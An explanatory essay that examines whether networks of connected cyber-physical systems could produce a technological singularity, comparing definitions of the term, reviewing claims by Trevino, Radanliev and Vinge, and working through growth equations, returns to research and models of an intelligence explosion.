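# Could Connected Cyber-Physical Systems Bring About a Technological Singularity?

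## Cyber-physical systems and the meanings of "singularity"

A cyber-physical system is a system in which computers sense a physical process, decide how to respond and act on it, usually in a loop that repeats for as long as the process runs. Anti-lock brakes, aircraft autopilots, power grids and most modern factories contain such systems. A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to foresee what comes next. Some writers have forecast that cyber-physical systems will bring about such a transition as they multiply and connect. The term "cyber-physical system" comes from engineering and has a fairly settled meaning, but "singularity" has at least three meanings, and the forecast changes with each of them.

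### A control loop in a plant

Suppose the contents of a tank in a chemical plant must stay at 70 °C. Steam from a pipe heats the tank, and a valve on the pipe controls how much steam gets through. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of such a setup in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and computes a response. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a switch, then changes the process.

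Suppose the valve normally stands 40% open, just enough to hold the temperature, and engineers have programmed the controller to open it 5 percentage points more for every degree the tank is too cold. A batch of cold liquid lowers the temperature to 67 °C. The sensor sends that reading to the controller, which calculates a gap of three degrees from the set point and commands the valve to open to 55%. More steam flows and the tank warms. The next reading is 69 °C, so the gap is one degree and the valve closes to 45%. At 70 °C it returns to 40% and stays there until something else disturbs the tank. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* includes the step that makes this sequence a loop, in which a process changed by a disturbance produces a new sensor signal that goes back to the controller.

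A control loop is therefore a kind of feedback that measures a deviation from a target and corrects it. A larger deviation produces a stronger correction. Engineers call the loop closed when the output affects the input, as the tank's temperature does here. In an open loop, the output follows fixed settings, so a valve fixed at 40% would not correct for the cold batch. Self-reinforcing feedback has the opposite effect to a control loop, because more of something produces still more of it. Forecasts of runaway growth depend on this kind of feedback.

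Real plants contain many loops, often nested. One loop may determine a variable that another loop's set point depends on, and a supervisory controller may send set points to dozens of local controllers and collect their readings. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Systems at different sites can also be linked. A power station's control system exchanges data with the transmission grid's control system so that generation matches demand. A railway control system polls sections of track for their condition and can stop a train before it enters a flooded stretch. In engineering, "connected" means only that readings or commands from one system reach another. Operators and engineers usually still choose the set points and adjust the control algorithms, and NIST regards human oversight as essential in most operations where a failure could endanger people.

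### The origin of the term, and the Internet of Things

Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) coined the term "cyber-physical systems" around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015). The programme of a workshop that NSF (2006) held on the subject in Austin that October lists Gill among the opening speakers. The idea is much older. Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, traces it to "cybernetics", a word that the mathematician Norbert Wiener took from the Greek for helmsman. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns. The control logic was already a computation, although it was carried out by analog circuits and mechanical parts where an engineer would now use a digital computer.

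Gill added scale to the idea of cyber-physical systems. *From Vision to Reality* (Gill, 2008), a talk at a workshop on transport, defines them to include both natural and man-made systems, even living ones, provided that a "computational core" coordinates, monitors or controls them. Gill pictured computing inside every physical component and networks at every scale. Gill expected the effects to be large from the start and suggested that they might dwarf those of the information revolution. The talk excludes desktop computing, traditional embedded systems (computers built into a single machine) and "today's sensor nets". These exclusions are slightly at odds with the definition, which admits systems that computers only monitor. Gill also says that control loops "must close at all scales", and this requirement has shaped how engineers use the term more than the broader definition has.

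By that strict standard, the tank controller on its own is too old-fashioned to count as a cyber-physical system. It does meet Lee's wider definition, in which computers monitor and control physical processes, usually with feedback, so that the computers and the processes affect each other.

The Internet of Things began in a different field. *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things* (Greer, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST study of the two terms, reports that most histories credit the phrase to Kevin Ashton, who used it in a 1999 presentation to Procter & Gamble. Ashton wanted to track goods through a supply chain with radio tags. The official definition still reflects that origin. ITU's *Overview of the Internet of things* (2012), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, requires only that a device be able to communicate. Sensing, acting on the surroundings,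 and storing or processing data are optional.

So a tag that reports the location of a crate of tomatoes and a thermometer that sends the tank's temperature to an engineer's phone are both devices on the Internet of Things, but neither changes what it monitors. The tank controller does, but if it has no link to a network outside the plant, it is a cyber-physical system in Lee's sense and not part of the Internet of Things. Many devices are both. For instance, a heating controller that a householder can adjust from a phone reports over a network and runs a control loop.

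Greer and colleagues doubt that this line will hold. They compared 31 published definitions of cyber-physical systems with 30 of the Internet of Things, along with 11 publications that set the two side by side, and found that recent definitions of the one would mostly serve for the other. Their main example is a smart refrigerator, and the label changes with its use:

- If the owner only browses the web on its screen, the refrigerator is a computer, and neither term fits.
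- If software inside it uses its own sensor to hold the temperature, Greer and colleagues call it a conventional embedded system and again withhold both terms. (Lee's definition would let it in.)
- If it sends readings to a remote maintenance service, and the service sends out a technician, both terms fit.

They reason that nobody collects data for its own sake. A person or a program somewhere uses the readings to do something, and if that use counts as part of the system, even a device that only reports belongs to a loop.

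That is a fair point about whole systems, but it relies on a technician to close the loop. NIST's guide has a similar case, in which a sensor detects that a server room is too hot and control-room staff switch on a second air-conditioning unit. The room gets cooler, just as the tank got warmer, but here a person connects the reading to the action. The difference may not matter much for most engineering standards, but it matters a great deal to a forecast that machines will come to drive change by themselves, so the older distinction is worth keeping for that purpose. An Internet of Things device can send or receive data without controlling anything, whereas a cyber-physical system acts on the physical process. A count of connected devices includes both, so it does not give the number of control loops.

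### Three senses of "singularity"

Writers on technology borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and have since used it in several ways. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews definitions and models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth and curves fitted to historical data. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the usage as inconsistent and says that AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much. This section distinguishes three senses of the word.

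**A change too large to see past.** The earliest source is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958) recalls an undated conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The account is a single secondhand sentence and does not mention intelligent machines. "Singularity" here means a break in history so deep that experience from before it is a poor guide to what follows. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point around which a function comes arbitrarily near to every possible value, however closely one zooms in. This image would suit a future nobody can predict, but Ulam does not say whether either of them intended it. Much later, Trevino (2020), in *Cyber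 Physical Systems*, used the word in roughly this sense when he called cyber-physical systems themselves a technological singularity.

**Greater-than-human intelligence.** History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces this second idea to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

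Good's word was "explosion", and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the idea to von Neumann's word, "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Ulam's sentence but gives the word a different meaning. Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argues, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The superhuman intellect could be a single computer, but in Vinge's account it might also come from a large computer network together with its users, a very close union of people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain.

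In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero and the value grows without limit. If the variable is time and the function becomes infinite at a definite date, this is called a finite-time singularity. Suppose a factory's output doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then occur before year sixteen. Under exponential growth, with the doubling time fixed at eight years, output in year sixteen would be only four times its starting level, and it would remain finite at every later date. No real factory can have infinite output, so the accelerating pattern must stop describing the factory by year sixteen.

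Other writers divide the subject differently. According to the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes three schools: accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; the event horizon, meaning a future that cannot be predicted, which he associates with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, which he associates with Good. Vinge and Good fall into different schools, although both write about superhuman intellect, because Vinge's essay uses all three senses of "singularity" within a few paragraphs. Vinge reports that science-fiction writers feel an opaque wall across the future, which is the first sense. Superhuman intelligence, the second sense, causes the wall. Each new generation of minds may then create the next on a still shorter time scale, which resembles the shrinking intervals of the third sense. Vinge calls this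 process "an exponential runaway", though exponential growth never reaches infinity.

Consider, then, the sentence "Connected factories will bring about a singularity within thirty years."

In Ulam's sense of "singularity", the claim is that factories will change work, wealth or politics so thoroughly that someone living today could not describe the resulting world. This does not require the factories to be intelligent or their output to follow any particular curve.

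In Good and Vinge's sense of "singularity", the claim is that within thirty years the factories will either form an intellect that surpasses the human one or help to produce it. This could be true even if the output of goods rose by only a few per cent a year.

In the mathematical sense, the claim is incomplete until someone specifies a quantity, such as tonnes of steel, robots built or total output. The doubling time of that quantity must keep shrinking, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity within the thirty years. A network of factories that doubled its production every two years would produce more than thirty thousand times as much at the end of the period as at the beginning. That might well be a singularity in Ulam's sense, but it would not be one in the mathematical sense, because the doubling time would stay constant.

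## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

To check a forecast of a singularity, a reader needs to know what its author means by the word, what would drive the change, what evidence supports the forecast and when the change should happen. Published claims about cyber-physical systems rarely include all four. The word also appears in production engineering, where Putnik writes of a "manufacturing singularity". The statements that deal most directly with connected systems come from Marty Trevino, a security strategist; Petar Radanliev and co-authors, who study cyber risk; and Vernor Vinge.

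### Systems that outrun human understanding

Trevino worried in a January 2020 article for PRISM, a US defence journal, that American commanders can no longer make sense of the networks around them. He argues that cyber-physical systems unite the digital and physical worlds and can reconfigure and reorganise themselves while running in closed loops. He adds that they can incorporate machine learning now and fuller artificial intelligence later, often in ways that people cannot observe. He concludes that they are "nothing less than the technological singularity of our time". His use of "singularity" is close to Ulam's.

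Trevino offers maps he made for the essay as evidence. Each dot on the first map stands for a network of at least 100 cyber-physical systems in a single industry, such as oil and gas, and a team of analysts could still work through the dots. The last map, which adds clusters of 10,000 or more Internet of Things devices, is too crowded for that, even though it covers only one minute and records only whether devices are present. An analyst who also wanted 100 features of each device over a whole day would need software.

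That is a fair argument for better software, but it concerns the quantity of data. A national telephone network carries more calls than anyone could follow, yet engineers can predict fairly well how busy it will be next year. Trevino also expects people to overcome the difficulty. He recommends machine learning, three-dimensional displays and even wearable devices that would let a commander feel that something in the data is wrong. If such tools can restore understanding, people can foresee what follows the change, and "singularity" is too strong a word for it.

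Reorganisation is the nearest thing to a mechanism in the essay, and it does not produce growth. A network that reroutes traffic around a broken link has reorganised itself and is no larger afterwards. Trevino gives no date either, since he thinks the shift is already happening. His only remark about speed is that devices and their actions multiply every minute "in a power curve distribution fashion". Without an exponent or a single data point, nobody could show that statement to be wrong. (If he means that the number rises as a fixed power of time, such as its square, the growth would eventually be slower than exponential.)

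### "Inevitable and autonomous"

Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020) make a stronger-sounding claim in *Artificial intelligence in cyber physical systems*. They argue that the evolution of AI in cyber-physical systems is "inevitable and autonomous" because these systems contain more and more connected devices. Their subject is "artificial cognition", meaning AI in a network of people, processes, data and things. The claim is about decisions passing from people to AI, which is not a singularity in any of the three senses.

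They do offer a mechanism. Connected devices produce streams of data, and companies and governments can profit from analysing the data almost as it arrives. Only AI can analyse so much data that quickly, so AI will take on more and more economic and social decisions.

The economic pressure is real, and this may well be right as a prediction of what companies will buy. But the conclusion is only that an organisation will use AI if it wants the value in its data and has no other way to get it. A regulator could forbid that use, or the data could turn out not to be worth analysing. The argument also doesn't involve the AI building more devices or improving itself, so there is no self-reinforcing feedback. Radanliev and colleagues also give an example that fits badly with "autonomous". They write that Covid-19 contact-tracing apps all depended on people entering information, and that in some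 situations such input is worth far more than anything devices report.

Their evidence is a taxonomy drawn from more than 90 academic, government and industry papers, mostly from 2010 to 2020. They picked out the recurring concepts and sorted them into "communities", "processes", "societies" and "platforms". They then used these groups to redraw a five-level diagram of cyber-physical systems from 2015 with four levels.

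A taxonomy of published papers can show what researchers were writing about and which technologies they expected to go together, but it can't show that anything is inevitable. An argument for inevitability would also have to look at cases that might have gone the other way, such as industries that connected their machines and left the decisions with people. The literature search was a poor way to find such cases because it targeted papers that dealt with AI and cyber-physical systems together. Radanliev and colleagues also infer from the two diagrams that AI is evolving much faster than industry's understanding of it. But they drew the newer diagram themselves, from a literature that had acquired many new terms, and new terms are weak evidence that the technology is advancing faster. Ninety papers about a technology could be sorted just as neatly even if the technology never arrived. The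 psychologist Steven Pinker, in IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* (2008), lists nuclear-powered cars and domed cities among the futures of his childhood that never arrived.

The paper claims less at the end than in its abstract. Radanliev and colleagues explain that they postulated the transformation of AI from the start and did not set out to confirm it. They admit to "considerable assumptions and guesses" and ask for more empirical research. In a later paper, *Super-forecasting the ‘technological singularity’ risks from artificial intelligence*, Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022) do use the word "singularity". They mean a superintelligence that sets off runaway growth, and they write that this "seems inevitable". The support they cite is I. J. Good's paper from the 1960s. Their own forecasts concern cybersecurity, and they give no date for the singularity.

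### From waking networks to Digital Gaia

By "singularity" Vinge always means the arrival of superhuman intellect, but over the years he gave embedded devices a larger part in his account. In 1993 he wrote that if networking spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". In context, this describes how the event might look to people living through it rather than its mechanism. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, while natural selection has to wait for animals to live or die. Vinge expected a superhuman mind to bring another jump of that kind, and such a mind would not need any sensors.

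By 2005 Vinge was treating the devices as a separate path to the Singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, imagines small communicating processors in everything, so that every object knows what and where it is and can talk to its neighbours. He named the idea Digital Gaia in his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum and defined it as a network of embedded microprocessors "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". He thought people could argue for years about whether the Internet had become superhuman, but that Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, widened the definition to "networked sensors/effectors/logic". Control engineers call effectors actuators, so this later version is a network of cyber-physical systems and not just of devices that report.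 Vinge called it "a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity".

Vinge's notes give little explanation of why it is credible. The only examples under that heading are two novels by Karl Schroeder, in one of which specks of dust evolve an aircraft on request. Vinge may have said more aloud. His broader argument is that so many kinds of research might lead to a singularity that at least one will probably succeed. This supports the general forecast more than it supports Digital Gaia. The argument is also weaker if the paths can all fail together, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that three of his four paths depended on better computer hardware.

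The definition depends almost entirely on the words "sufficiently effective", but Vinge does not explain how many processors it would take, how they would have to be connected or what they would have to do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reports in IEEE Spectrum that at a conference in 2007 he asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, then probably the largest in the world. Norvig said it had not. One answer about one network of servers is weak evidence, but if Vinge had specified the size at which a network should meet his definition, an answer like Norvig's could have counted against his claim.

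Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from the 2008 essay in which Vinge suggests that a successful experiment could transform the world within hours. He mentions the Slammer worm, a program that spread rapidly between computers. But a worm copies itself onto existing machines and stops when it runs out of them. A network that had to make its own sensors and motors could not grow like that. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 covers superhuman intelligence by any path, and he never gave a separate window for Digital Gaia.

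### A loop that could drive the growth

Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes the kind of feedback loop that Trevino and Radanliev leave out, though it deals with the Internet and its users rather than factories. People who share a medium can build on what others have left there, as Wikipedia's editors do when they improve one another's articles without meeting. A better medium leads to faster innovation, and some of the innovations improve the medium.

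For the mathematics he borrows a model of world population, in which N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the upper equation, population rises towards bT, the number of people that current technology can support. In the lower one, technology improves faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to invent things. If population keeps pace with technology, NT grows in proportion to T². Each doubling of T then takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings of the imaginary factory's output.

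The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. It fails after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen suggests that the feedback has shifted from the number of people to their health, education and wealth, which he admits may be hard to quantify. Several authors have extrapolated to a singularity around 2040, give or take a decade or two, but Heylighen does not want to put much emphasis on the date.

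In this model, people do the inventing. For cyber-physical systems to bring about a singularity, connected machines would have to do a large share of the inventing or the building.

### The argument in four premises

With that substitution, the strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Connecting cyber-physical systems adds capability, so that together they can do useful things that the same systems could not do separately.
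2. People or machines use enough of this capability to build more such systems or to improve the technology in them.
3. The return grows with scale, so that a large network expands by a higher percentage each year than it did when it was small.
4. Nothing stops the process before it has changed the world beyond what people today could foresee.

If all four are true, doubling times shrink and a singularity in Ulam's sense follows. If doubling times shrank fast enough, the growth would also follow the curve of a finite-time singularity for a while. The argument needs a further premise to reach a singularity in Good and Vinge's sense, which is that the network, or something it helps to design, surpasses the human intellect. Nobody can derive a date from the argument without measuring how fast the network is growing now and how quickly that rate is rising.

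**Does connection add capability?** Suppose a supervisory controller links ten tanks like the one that must stay at 70 °C. If the plant still spoils as many batches and uses as much steam as before, the link has added data but no capability. The comparison has to keep the equipment the same, because a company that connects its plant may also replace old valves, which could explain any improvement. Nordmann (2008) gives a medical example in *Singular Simplicity*. Chips can now take many measurements from a single drop of blood, but doctors already have more physiological information than they can use. Nordmann argues that without advances in pathology and other fields, nobody will be able to do much with the extra data.

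**Does the capability go back into machines or technology?** A thermostat that lowers a family's gas bill does not build more thermostats, and the family may spend the savings on a holiday. This premise would look weaker if only a small and unchanging share of what connected systems produce went into making or designing more of them, or if each new machine took as much human work as the last. Vinge proposed a similar test in 1993. He expected that, if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody would have managed to automate hardware design.

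A positive result here could also have another cause. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a loop in which AI makes discoveries and improves its own algorithms, software or hardware. An AI does not need a connected factory to find a better algorithm. If that loop accelerated, it would support a forecast about AI but leave open how much the cyber-physical systems had contributed.

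**Does the return grow with scale?** It does not if growth is only exponential, or if the doubling time lengthens as the network expands. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. The return might even shrink. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, wonders whether the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then bring the same fixed improvement in software, so software would improve linearly while hardware grew exponentially. In Vinge's view, the signs to look for are failures of large software projects, weak demand for faster hardware, and software too poor to support research on new hardware.

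**Does anything stop it early?** The premise that nothing will is the hardest to test in advance, because a limit may not show in a growth curve until the growth reaches it. The population model fitted more than two thousand years of data and then failed. It is more useful to look at what the growth consumes. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins objects in IEEE Spectrum that exponential growth needs exponentially more matter, energy and time. Rising prices or longer delivery times for a part that every new machine needs would be early evidence for his view. So would breakdowns that multiplied faster than the machines. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* calls glitches and power failures a "resistive term", similar to friction in an equation of motion.

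The word "early" also needs a threshold. A forecaster might predict that yearly robot production will rise a hundredfold before any limit stops it. Without a threshold, believers and sceptics can interpret any slowdown as either a pause or the end of growth, whichever suits their view.

### Large change and runaway change

The usual mistake in this debate is to show that a change will be large and then assume it will be self-accelerating. Trevino does this when he moves from systems that will alter business, government and war to a technological singularity. Evidence that connection is useful supports the first premise and perhaps some of the second, but not the other two.

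Suppose that linking the ten tanks cuts the plant's use of steam by 20%. If every chemical plant did the same, the effect on fuel use could be very large. But linking the tanks produces this saving only once. Later improvements can only reduce the steam use that remains, so the total reduction can never exceed the amount the plant used at the start.

Changes of this kind have also happened on a much larger scale. Nordmann's grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and over her lifetime child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less progress than she did. One family's list of inventions is weak evidence about the pace of technology in general, but if he is even roughly right, a period of enormous change was followed by a slower one.

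The change could be large even without a runaway. Hawkins expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly soon, but he sees "no runaway growth in intelligence". That future would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Hawkins's, which requires runaway growth.

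## Telling runaway growth from ordinary growth

A control loop holds a process steady, as the controller on the heated tank keeps it at 70 °C, and adding more loops doesn't produce growth. A plant's ten thousand controllers might each hold a temperature steady, but they don't make the plant bigger from one year to the next.

Reversing one sign in the controller's program would produce self-reinforcing feedback. The valve would then open further for every degree the tank was too hot. A tank at 71 °C would get more steam, which would heat it further, and the valve would keep opening until it was fully open. Only the temperature would run away, which would spoil the batch but not increase the number of machines in the plant.

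### What has to feed back

A stock of machines can grow by itself only if some of its output becomes more machines or better ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give an example in which a system reinvests a tenth of its output. At that rate, if 200 machines make 20 new ones a year, the owner keeps 2 and sells 18, and the stock grows by 1% a year.

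Once there are 400 machines, 1% growth takes 4 new machines a year instead of 2. If the 400 machines make 40 a year, double the earlier output, the owner keeps 4 and growth stays at 1%. If they make 50, the owner keeps 5 and growth rises to 1.25%. If they make only 30, the owner keeps 3 and growth falls to 0.75%. All three cases involve self-reinforcing feedback, but the growth rate rises only when output more than doubles.

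Reinvestment can mean building more machines or finding better designs. The economists Trammell and Korinek review models of both and find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This supports a forecast based on factories, provided production is fully automated.

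### One equation, three outcomes

A single equation covers all these cases:

dx/dt = a·x^p

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of robots, and t is time in years. The left side, dx/dt, is how fast x is rising at a given moment. The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how the speed changes as x grows, because doubling x multiplies dx/dt by 2^p. In the machine example, p is 1 if output goes from 20 to 40, about 1.3 if it goes to 50 and about 0.6 if it goes to 30.

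Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as x grows. If p is exactly 1, the rate stays at a, and the growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with x, and the growth is called hyperbolic.

To find x at a given date, collect the x terms on one side, as x^(−p) dx = a dt, and integrate from the starting value x0. Unless p is 1, the result is

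x^(1−p) = x0^(1−p) + (1−p)·a·t

When p is below 1, the right side increases steadily, so x keeps growing but is finite at every date. When p is above 1, the same formula is easier to read as

1/x^(p−1) = 1/x0^(p−1) − (p−1)·a·t

Now the right side shrinks at a constant pace and reaches zero at a definite time. The left side can be zero only if x is infinite. This happens at

t = 1/(a·(p−1)·x0^(p−1))

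That date is the finite-time singularity. When p is 1, the solution is x = x0·e^(at), which never becomes infinite.

Suppose x starts at 1 and a is 0.14 per year, so that growth begins at 14% a year whatever the exponent.

| Exponent p | x after 10 years | x after 20 years | x after 50 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 20 | never |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 202 | never |
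| 1 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 1,097 | never |
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 26.7 | about 169,000 | after about 71 years |
| 1.5 | 11.1 | – | – | after about 14 years |

After ten years, each of the curves for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 differs from the next by about a tenth, a gap that a careless count of robots could hide. After fifty years, the highest is more than 800 times the lowest.

Hyperbolic growth also occurs in the real world. Davidson and colleagues list five successive doublings of the human population, from about 200 million in the year 0 to 6.4 billion in 2000, which took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

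### An exponent close to one

The model has a singularity only if the exponent p is above 1, and the date depends on how far above 1 it is, so a small error in p can change the date greatly. With the same starting values, the singularity is 71 years away if p is 1.1, 143 years if it is 1.05 and 714 years if it is 1.01.

Economists have tried to measure something equivalent for AI research, where better software can help to improve software. They usually report the "returns to research", meaning the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth accelerates if the returns are above 1. (The returns and p fall on the same side of 1, though they are usually not equal.)

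Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The best estimates of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 per year on a logarithmic scale, which gives returns of 1.07. But the growth rate of staff could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.15, and that uncertainty alone would put the returns between 1.44 and 0.80.

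With all the inputs uncertain, the 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. For runaway growth, Tadepalli also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to rise fast enough. Growth ran away in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. Other central estimates in the paper's comparison run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also reports that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

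Davidson and colleagues rely on an argument rather than a measurement for a loop that includes physical work. They consider robots that build the factories that make computer chips. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives returns of exactly 1. Returns are higher if the robots also help improve robot technology, and lower if raw materials become harder to extract. They put the chance of acceleration at very roughly 80%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The reasoning is sensible, but returns of 1 are exactly the threshold for acceleration, so the 80% is a judgement about which of the two unmeasured effects is larger.

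They also argue that the returns of separate loops add up when the loops feed one another. Two loops with returns of 0.6 would each slow down alone, but together they would have returns of 1.2. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which research sectors help one another and higher output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This is the strongest argument that connection matters, but one loop's output has to become an input to the other, so a shared stream of temperature readings would not be enough.

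*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much warning an observer could get from watching the growth itself, under favorable assumptions. The observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating in a known way, with an error rate of at most 5%. Progress starts at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, and the exponent is set at 1.39 purely for illustration. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about seven months and leaves about ten before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take seventeen months and leave less than two months. Growth that comes in large steps, such as whole new factories, might therefore give little warning.

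The equation is also an assumption. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if dx/dt is proportional to x·log(x), x eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never reaches infinity. If x grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, and ten percentage points more each month after that, it would still be finite at every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how x grows at every size, including sizes nobody has observed. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence of a coming singularity.

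### What explodes, and who would notice

The computer scientist Toby Walsh begins *The Singularity May Never Be Near* with what he calls two quibbles. The first is that the exponential growth many forecasters describe is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve has no special date. Walsh still uses the word for the rest of the article.

His other quibble is about scale. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line, so "exponential growth in intelligence" means little until someone says how to measure intelligence. Infinity is harder to remove by changing the scale. Ord points out that if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too.

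However, some changes of scale can create or remove a singularity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose skill rises steadily from 0 towards 1, the score for perfect play. If skill is instead measured as 1/(1 − score), it becomes infinite when the program reaches perfect play, even though the last small improvement matters no more than the others. This problem affects forecasts about factories less, because robots and tonnes of steel are natural units, while "capability" has none.

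Walsh's more serious objection is that returns may diminish. If a system at level 100 improves by 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it can keep improving for ever without passing 200. This is a stricter limit than an exponent below 1, since with p = 0.5 growth slows but x still passes every level eventually. Walsh says most AI systems have followed this kind of pattern, with easy gains first and great difficulty later. He also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake": the more people understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

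Part of Walsh's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2016 that every advance in deep-learning algorithms had come from human effort rather than from the algorithms improving themselves. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. AI systems therefore now contribute to the research that improves them. This doesn't show whether the returns diminish, which Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 also leaves open.

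Hutter asks who would be able to see an explosion. He calls software minds that take part in it "insiders" and ordinary humans "outsiders". If faster computers speed up the insiders and their virtual world equally, the only change the insiders notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see the insiders speed up and for a while can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later they can measure only coarse physical properties, and the insiders' activity may look like noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, even though computing speed has exploded.

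Hutter also considers adding more minds without making any of them faster. A larger society may produce more inventions per year, and it might count as a single superhuman mind, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But he sees no clear reason why the society's intelligence should keep increasing without limit as it grows. Vinge's Digital Gaia depends on intelligence increasing with numbers in this way.

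Outsiders could still follow the physical side of the process. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. In both, he expects robots in factories to make the hardware from designs the insiders supply. People might not understand those designs, but at least for a time they could count the factories and measure their use of power and metal. They could not miss an outward explosion, since it would compete with them for resources.

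### Growth that stops short of infinity

Nothing physical can become infinite, and Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects otherwise. A model that predicts an infinite value can still be useful over a limited range, and that range may include most of what matters. With p = 1.5 in the example above, x passes 100 after 12.9 years and 1,000 after 13.8, and it would become infinite after 14.3. If growth stopped at 1,000, the formula would be wrong only for about the last five months.

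Hutter makes a similar point about computers. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a strict singularity, but that today's machines are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would transform the world anyway. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress taking place within months, which doesn't require infinite growth. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack ten years of progress into each year.

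This is a good reply, but it means the forecast also depends on how high the ceiling is. If growth had to stop at three times the starting level, x would get there after 7.8 years with p = 1 and after 7.4 years with p = 1.1, so ordinary and runaway growth would look almost the same.

A ceiling usually slows growth before stopping it. The simplest equation for this is dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. When x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, that term shrinks towards zero and growth levels off. With a = 0.14, a ceiling of 1,000 and a starting value of 1, x is 16.2 after twenty years, against 16.4 with no ceiling, so the first twenty years of data would show almost no sign of the limit. After fifty years, x is 523 instead of 1,097.

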